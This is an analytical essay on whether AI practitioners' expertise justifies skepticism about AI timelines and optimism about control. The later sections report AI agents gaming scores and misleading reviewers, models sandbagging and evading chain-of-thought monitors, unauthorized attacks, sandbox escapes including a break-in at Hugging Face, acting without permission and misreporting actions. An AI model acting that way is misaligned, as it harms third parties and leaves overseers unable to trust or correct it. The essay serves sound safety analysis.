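In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein examined when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. But they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen, and the person needs long practice in it with quick, unambiguous feedback.

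Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, because they had seen many sick babies and learned how each case turned out. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a stock's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters don't meet it either. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

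Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as on the person's knowledge, temperament, cognitive skills and strategies. His review of earlier research found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. An auditor might be reliable at assessing unpaid invoices but much less reliable at detecting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals.

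People are bad at noticing where their expertise ends, because a guess can feel as convincing as a skilled judgment. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term questions and very little on long-term ones. A financial analyst who is often right about a company's next quarter may feel equally sure about its next twenty years. AI practitioners seem to be in a similar position.

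A reputation in AI research doesn't establish skill at forecasting AI. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler treat superior, reproducible performance as part of the definition of expertise, and warn against identifying experts by credentials or reputation alone. AI researchers earn their reputations through papers and working systems, and few have a long public record of dated forecasts that anyone could score.

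### Failures, causes and dates

The arguments for capability skepticism involve judgments about what present systems fail at, why they fail, and how long it will take someone to fix these failures. Practitioners get very different feedback on each of these judgments.

AI practitioners get excellent feedback on how current models fail. A researcher can give a model a task, see the result within minutes, then reword the task and try again, thousands of times. Practitioners are therefore well placed to know the kind of thing Melanie Mitchell reports, that a model which solves advanced problems may stumble when someone rephrases an easy one.

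Even here expertise has limits, because Shanteau found that experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same, and AI models keep changing. A practitioner who learned the weaknesses of one generation of models can be confidently wrong about the next, especially if he has stopped testing models himself. It is also easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't, because one success proves the ability, while a failure may only mean that the researcher gave poor instructions or didn't provide the right tools. Practitioners' reports of what AI can do therefore deserve somewhat more trust than their reports of what it can't.

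Feedback on causes is slower and harder to interpret. A researcher who thinks that models fail at planning because they learn only from text could train one on video as well and see whether it improves. But that takes months and a lot of money, and any improvement might come from having more data rather than from the video itself. Sometimes other people's work provides the test, as when language models that translated well undercut Andrew Ng's 2015 argument from machine translation. But that took years, and a researcher may see only a handful of such tests in a career.

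Researchers also disagree about what AGI would require. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026. About 52% thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought that current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. These shares are rough because the sample is small. Still, we would expect more agreement than this if working with AI systems reliably taught people what the systems lack.

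Practitioners get almost no feedback on their forecasts of how long a remedy will take. Someone who predicted in 2016 that AI would match people in 2060 still doesn't know whether he was right, and he can't practice on earlier cases because the event can happen only once. The date also depends on how many ideas are missing, how much companies invest, and whether governments intervene. Knowledge of neural networks might help him estimate the first of these, but not the other two.

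A person's view about what will produce AGI doesn't determine when they expect it. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of the researchers said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% in three to five years. Those groups make up 68 of the 103 researchers, and 54 of the 103 said that a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, so at least 19 must have believed both that a breakthrough was needed and that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. They presumably thought that someone would make the breakthrough soon.

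Kahneman and Klein describe "wicked" environments, in which experience teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and confirmed his hunches. A research director could make a milder version of this mistake. If he is sure that an approach won't work, he won't fund it, and its lack of results in his laboratory will then seem to prove him right. The opposite error is just as possible, since a director who believes in an approach may fund it so generously that it makes some progress whatever its merits. Rival laboratories partly correct both errors.

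### What researchers answer when asked for a date

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers for dates in four surveys, using nearly identical questions each time. The main one concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026, the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of this has moved as follows:

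| Survey taken | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

This change is bigger than it looks, because someone who thinks every year brings the same chance of success should make the date one year later for each year that passes without it, just as a gambler who hasn't yet rolled a six still has the same expected wait. By 2024, that would have moved the 2016 answer to 2069. Researchers instead said 2042, 27 years earlier, so they must have taken the progress since 2016 as strong evidence that the machine was closer than they had thought.

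The largest change in the forecasts came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It may have been a sensible response to surprising evidence, or partly a response to excitement. All three changes were toward earlier dates, which is weak evidence that researchers have been too slow to revise. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should revise now. But even if changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would be toward earlier dates one time in eight. Each survey also drew a somewhat different group of respondents.

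The strongest reason to doubt these dates is that other respondents give much later ones when asked a closely related question. AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence and others about the full automation of labor, meaning when machines will be able to do every occupation, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the two dates should be close together. In the latest edition, the date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 edition in detail, and there the dates were 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks.

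Each respondent gets one of the two questions at random, so the two groups can't differ much in what they know. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of priests, nurses and plumbers, while "every task" makes them think of things a computer already does. A change of wording shifts the answer by much more than eight years of progress in AI did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers work out the date from their technical knowledge.

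The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves. Both steps require judgment. As a simplified example, suppose three researchers are certain that the machine will arrive in 2030, 2035 and 2100 respectively. If we average their dates, we get 2055. If we instead average the probabilities they give for arrival by each year, the average passes 50% in 2035.

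A single year also doesn't show how uncertain the respondents are. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, they gave a 10% chance by 2027 as well as the 50% chance by 2047, so the typical respondent took seriously both a date four years away and one 24 years away.

The respondents also do not represent all practitioners. For the latest edition, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. Those researchers see new systems first, so having too few of them may make the dates too late. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, warns that expert surveys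 may attract researchers who are unusually hopeful about their field, which would make the dates too early. The answers were also 21 months old by the time AI Impacts published them.

Whether forecast dates have moved depends on which earlier survey is the baseline. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, whose results first appeared in 2014, reported a median 50% date of about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The latest AI Impacts figure is close to that 50% date despite a decade of rapid progress, but it is very different from the figure in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Müller and Bostrom used different questions and respondents from AI Impacts, and these differences seem to matter about as much as the state of the technology.

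### The record on nearer forecasts

We can't yet score forecasts for 2050, but we can score forecasts about the next few years. Predicting next year's results is a different skill, and a person might do it well but still predict 2050 badly. However, someone who repeatedly misjudges next year should be less confident about 2050.

Opinions differ on how well AI researchers have forecast progress in their field. According to Jimmys Post's *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, a reposted press report from January 2024, Grace and her colleagues admit that AI researchers are not forecasting experts, but say that their 2016 survey did a "fairly good job" of predicting milestones. The philosopher Émile Torres replies in the same article that many AI experts have a poor track record, and that breakthroughs are so unpredictable that the field could go through another long slump.

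Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the institute's earlier forecasting work, both domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

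The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters for forecasts about AI. In late 2025 it asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

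That is a serious miss, but the hard section contained only 15 problems, according to a note beneath the institute's post, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the set that some AI system could solve. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts were clearly too cautious about what a single model would soon do, but the size of their error is uncertain.

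In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete. METR measures this by the time a human expert needs for the same task. On its stricter standard, a model's "time horizon" is the length of software task that it completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers:

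| | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which a model reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That horizon already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was within 25 minutes of the other two forecasts.

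The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that pace, a model would reach 8 hours around September 2027. For a model to get there only in 2030, the horizon would have to double about every two and a half to three years from 2027 onward. In effect, the experts predicted that progress would continue at a roughly normal pace for eight months and then become four or five times slower. The superforecasters expected a much milder slowdown.

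There could be good reasons to expect this. Investment might falter, or longer tasks might require abilities that shorter ones don't. The median answers to two questions also need not match any one person's forecast. But a general feeling that progress will soon slow down would produce the same pattern, and the panel had just underestimated progress in programming.

Even if the forecasts prove too low, they concern software, and METR's 80% standard allows one failure in five. The results are therefore strong evidence against the view that AI would remain poor at programming, but much weaker evidence against the view that it will remain poor at physical tasks.

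### Whether technical experts forecast differently

On LEAP, computer scientists' forecasts don't differ noticeably from economists', though they should if technical knowledge were very useful for predicting AI progress. The institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between its groups of experts across the questions in the panel's first three surveys. It found statistically significant differences in 32 (7.8%), while chance alone would produce about 20.

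This shows that a reader gains little by asking an AI researcher rather than a well-informed outsider when dangerous AI will arrive. Technical knowledge may still matter, because the economists on the panel may have learned what they know about AI from computer scientists. In that case, the relevant knowledge has already spread to anyone who follows the subject.

The disagreement within each group is far larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave at most 30%.

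### What supports the skeptic

People who expect AGI very soon have no better feedback than skeptics, and the deadlines for some of their forecasts have already passed. In December 2024 Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Nine months after that deadline, fewer than a quarter of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AI had reached even AGI, which the poll defined as AI that does a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person. Murphy and colleagues note that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence.

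The institute also asked the panel about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can outcompete any software engineer, compress years of research into weeks and develop new cures for cancer by itself. It reported that the average expert gave this a 23% chance. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* argues that the report probably misstates the experts' answers. Even if the figure is accurate, the average expert thought slower progress was more likely.

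Forecasters who specialize in short timelines revise them often. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references. "After All" suggests that the group had moved its forecast away from 2027 and then returned to it. Forecasters who follow the evidence should revise often, but a date that can move back and forth like this is a poor basis for planning.

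Skeptics can also point to the gap between doing well on a test and doing useful research. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which three teams of four applied AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with Claude, ChatGPT or similar tools. According to its subtitle, the research didn't work even though the AI did. The participants found AI useful for reviewing literature, refining ideas and carrying out a plan they had already specified, but they struggled to absorb, check and combine all its output before the deadline.

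This fits the common observation that AI does better when someone else has defined the task, and it suggests that people's ability to check AI's work could slow research down even if AI keeps improving. But it is very weak evidence about when dangerous AI will arrive. Every team used AI, so we don't know whether they would have done better without it, and few researchers could write a good empirical paper in 100 minutes by any method. The bottleneck was also partly human, so it would not slow an AI system that could check its own work or one that nobody insisted on checking.

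The panel's forecast of AGI itself may be the best support for the skeptic, because the experts made it in the spring of 2026, knowing about recent progress. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Panelists estimated the chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did.

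The median expert gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Since the experts' dates assume that AGI arrives this century, we have to multiply them by 0.80 to get the overall chances, which are approximate because they combine medians from different questions:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

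So the typical expert still thought it more likely than not that AGI would arrive after 2050, or not at all. Most of this panel would agree with a practitioner who says AGI won't arrive in the next ten years, but not with one who says it won't arrive this century.

As with other definitions of AGI, AI could become dangerous before or after it meets this one. For example, a system wouldn't qualify if a company used it only internally or if it cost ten times as much as a human worker, but it could be dangerous in either case.

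The panel's long-run expectations changed only a little after nine months of surprises. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of these respondents stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The experts may have been right to distinguish test scores from effects on society, or slow to learn, and it will take years to find out which.

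### How much a practitioner's date is worth

When experts lack good feedback, a simple formula sometimes outperforms them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical predictions. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were better in eight. Formulas have an advantage in noisy environments because they apply weak cues consistently.

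Extending the trend is therefore a serious alternative to asking an expert when predicting METR's time horizons over the next year or so. But a formula needs similar past cases, a reliable measure of the outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change. There are no past arrivals of dangerous AI, there is no agreed way to measure the danger threshold, and a new method or a collapse in investment could break any trend. So the poor quality of experts' predicted dates doesn't mean we should trust an extrapolated trend instead.

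It doesn't mean that dangerous AI is close, either. If practitioners can't tell when it will arrive, it could come later than they expect as well as sooner. What their lack of feedback does undermine is confidence, and capability skepticism supports a low estimate of risk only when the skeptic is confident. The skeptic from the earlier example puts the chance of dangerous AI by 2100 at 2%. Suppose we compare her with an equally qualified colleague who accepts the panel's 80%, and who thinks that AGI would be past the danger threshold. If we give weight *w* to her view and the rest to her colleague's, the combined arrival probability is:

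0.02*w* + 0.80(1 − *w*)

With equal weights, this is 41%. To lower it to 5%, we would have to give her view about 96% of the weight. That would be reasonable if she had a long record of better forecasts, or an argument her colleague couldn't answer. But her technical knowledge can't justify it, since her colleague has the same knowledge. She might still defend a low figure by arguing that AGI would not be dangerous, but that depends more on power and defenses than on machine learning.

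AI Impacts makes a modest case for listening to researchers' forecasts anyway. Any AI policy relies on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision. It treats the forecasts as rough estimates that call for closer study. That seems about right for the full range of answers, which shows that people who know the technology well consider both 2035 and 2100 plausible. The range gives little reason to rely on any one practitioner's date.

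We should defer to practitioners much more about present systems than about how long future advances will take. If a practitioner has tested recent models and says they fail at a certain kind of task, he is probably right. His explanation of the failure is worth considering, and it deserves more weight if he has used it to predict which tasks the next models would fail. But an economist who reads the same papers could estimate equally well whether a fix will take forty years.

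## What technical expertise can show about keeping capable AI under control

Controllability optimism combines three claims, and practitioners are well placed to judge only the one about present models:

- Training makes today's AI systems behave more or less as their developers intend.
- The same methods will work on systems more capable than whoever oversees them.
- Companies and governments will apply those methods, even when this is slow and expensive.

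Developers can directly test whether they can control present models. They change the training, run the model again and see what happens, which gives them the quick, clear feedback that reliable judgment depends on. Nobody can get such feedback on systems that don't exist yet, so practitioners have to extrapolate from weaker ones. Skill at training neural networks is also little help in predicting whether companies will pay for safeguards, which depends on competition, management and law.

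### What training can fix today

Some of the best evidence for the optimist comes from an August 2026 experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a small open model with it, and send the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

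share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 60% to 90% on a test would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this figure across several tests, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on one of them.

For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

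The comparison with people makes the agents' result look more impressive than it is. The 28 human researchers, all of whom had published work on one of the faults, had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

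Chen and colleagues' result still strongly supports the view that training can reduce a known, measurable fault in a present model. The training may also do harm that the experiment could not detect. The models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check for lost ability would have rejected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The experiment also did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

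Tests like these also cover only the faults that someone has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, which then failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. An optimist can reasonably compare this to the trial and error that made aircraft safe. The process worked because the early failures were small enough to learn from, and a critic would not expect that of every future model.

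### Better behaved, but able to do more harm

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk from misalignment in its models as very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports no new concerning alignment properties and notes that the company had rated Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable overall, as posing "very low alignment risk". Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do, but it also has a commercial interest in rating their risk as low.

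The reasons for a low risk rating matter as much as the rating. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 rates the risk as very low but not negligible. It argues in part that the model could not have undermined Anthropic's assessment of it, partly because the model has limited reliability on complex tasks. This is a kind of capability skepticism about a single model. It may well be correct, but it will stop applying once models become reliable on such tasks, so a series of low ratings is weaker evidence that capable AI can be controlled than it seems.

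According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described this later model as both its best-aligned so far and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because expected harm depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much damage it does each time. If a new model misbehaves a third as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is more than three times as high.

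The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that, in general, alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is low. He quotes Anthropic's risk rating for Opus 4.8, which was "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". But "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, so we can't tell from the rating whether the increase should worry anyone.

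Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, raise the same problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehavior about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra carried out an unauthorized attack on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) in 29.2% of runs in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5, which took a smaller set of tests, never did.

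These results are compatible. AISI tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards and counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. A weaker model might try just as often and fail. The optimist can add that nobody came to harm and that Astra may have realized it was in a simulation. But skill can't fully explain Astra's behavior, because the model sometimes continued after the instructions had explicitly ruled out such targets, or reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. AISI classed this as a failure to follow instructions. Completed attacks are also the more relevant measure for estimating conditional risk, since they reflect both a system's willingness and its ability.

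### From weaker systems to stronger ones

In most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a strong AI system corrected much weaker ones, but the hard problem will be correcting systems stronger than the overseer. The team also ran a small test of this harder case. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 to Sonnet's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks). In the best of more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

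This is encouraging for Jan Leike's plan to have each generation of AI align the next. The plan needs only small steps, so the narrow gap between the two models is not a serious objection. But the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some training relevant to alignment, and a single step can't show whether errors would build up over ten steps.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a second experiment on the same problem, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers usually measure success by how much of the gap the strong model closes between the weaker model's performance and the performance it would reach if trained on correct answers. According to Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 found methods that closed 97% of that gap in five days,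 while human researchers had closed 23% in seven.

Calculating these percentages requires knowing the correct answers. Critics worry about cases where a system does work that no person can check, so nobody knows the answers. The experiment therefore shows that AI is good at finding training methods when people can score the results. That could be extremely useful, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when they can't.

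Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that some faults may appear only after a model has been working for days, which would make each test take much longer. Alignment could then keep improving but still fall behind capability, which is easier to measure.

Their automated researchers also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance, and in eight it had tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. Optimists can cite this as evidence that the checks worked, although the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A system that did try might be flagged less often despite being less trustworthy.

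Even accurate tests of individual models might not predict how those models behave together. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

### Reading the model's reasoning

When training fails, oversight has to catch the resulting problems. One of the best tools for this is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which another AI system can read and flag for concerns. This method depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning to do anything difficult, and on that reasoning being a fair guide to what it will do.

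Both assumptions are weaker for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without being detected, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors in certain sabotage tasks. Transformer reports that AISI found Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing anything down, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour. OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak has said he is "deeply worried" by the trend.

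OpenAI's interpretation is fairly reassuring. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text. Astra also breaks security rules less often than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. The company has extended monitoring to every outside use in which Astra operates tools, despite the cost.

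Lower visibility makes good results harder to interpret. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor catches 80% of these cases, flagging eight. If the monitor flags only four cases per 1,000 tasks for a newer model, that model may have misbehaved five times, with the monitor still catching 80%, or ten times, with the monitor catching only 40%.

This doubt doesn't make OpenAI's figures worthless, because monitors can also see what a model does, and some misbehavior is obvious whatever the model writes. But the fall in flags can't be treated as good news independent of the fall in visibility. Practitioners have measured both, but judging how far the loss of visibility undermines the fall in flags takes evidence from outside the chain of thought. OpenAI says it needs methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

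### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious test of control so far happened by accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skill got out of their isolated environments, contacted one another without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11, but it was July 19 before OpenAI's security alarms led the company to the agents.

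OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) offers considerable support for optimism about control. The agents ran without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers. In later tests, the model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used its normal ChatGPT setup and instructions. The evaluation was also badly suited to safe behavior, since it gave agents tasks that may have had no solution and gave them no good way to stop. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

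The agents showed no sign of hostility, either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). Some agents refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical.

Critics can accept all of this and still find the incident alarming. The agents' only goal was to pass a test, yet pursuing it led them to break into another company and collect access and information that might be useful later. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts roughly this behavior, even without malice. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but carried on under the mistaken assumption that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, and at least one of these went ahead after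 another agent told it to. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems will be mere tools.

The hundredfold reduction is impressive, but the number of violations that remain depends on how many tasks a company runs. If a model broke its limits in one task out of 100, the reduction would bring that to one in 10,000. A company that ran a million tasks would still expect about 100 violations.

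OpenAI also says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is probably true, but OpenAI had already studied the incident and used what it learned to make a monitor better at spotting that kind of behavior, so the system may do worse on something new.

#### A fault in the setup or in the training

LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. It traced part of the behavior to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. During one of the research model's training runs, complex forms of cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to what happened in July.

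Anthropic researchers had reported a related effect in 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive, and more willing to sabotage work, in other situations. Optimists can point out that the bad behavior spread much less when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Critics can reply that ordinary safety training had only partly fixed the model, which behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

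Better isolation would be enough to prevent a repeat if the test setup was the cause, but if training had taught the model to cheat, isolation would only contain the problem, and a more capable model might need stronger isolation. The evidence points to both causes. According to The Decoder, METR says that a full investigation could take weeks or months and should establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13. The agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems for six days after July 13.

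### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set. It sometimes went ahead without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also reported its own actions less accurately than its predecessor did. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

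An optimist would see the reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release as control working as it should, because OpenAI tested the model, found deceptive behavior, and accepted a commercial loss before any customer was at risk. OpenAI plans to find the cause, then train later models on the same base to behave better, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

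The critic objects that the fault appeared at all. Astra had behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, and a practitioner who extrapolated from that would have expected the next version to be better still. Instead, the next version was worse in two of the respects that matter most for control. The apparent cause, persistence, is also worrying because it makes an agent useful as well as more likely to push past a limit. One bad version doesn't show that the problem will keep growing, but it does show that a trend based on two models can be unreliable.

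Another incident that month gave the optimist better evidence. On September 20, a different research model, meant to train without internet access, got through a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes. In July, detection had taken eight days from the first break-in at Hugging Face. This time the monitoring worked on a real, new case, whereas the earlier claim was about what monitoring would have caught.

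People responded more slowly than the monitor, and OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, the company had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was a false alarm. If this alert belonged in that category, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its defenses. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. It stressed that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

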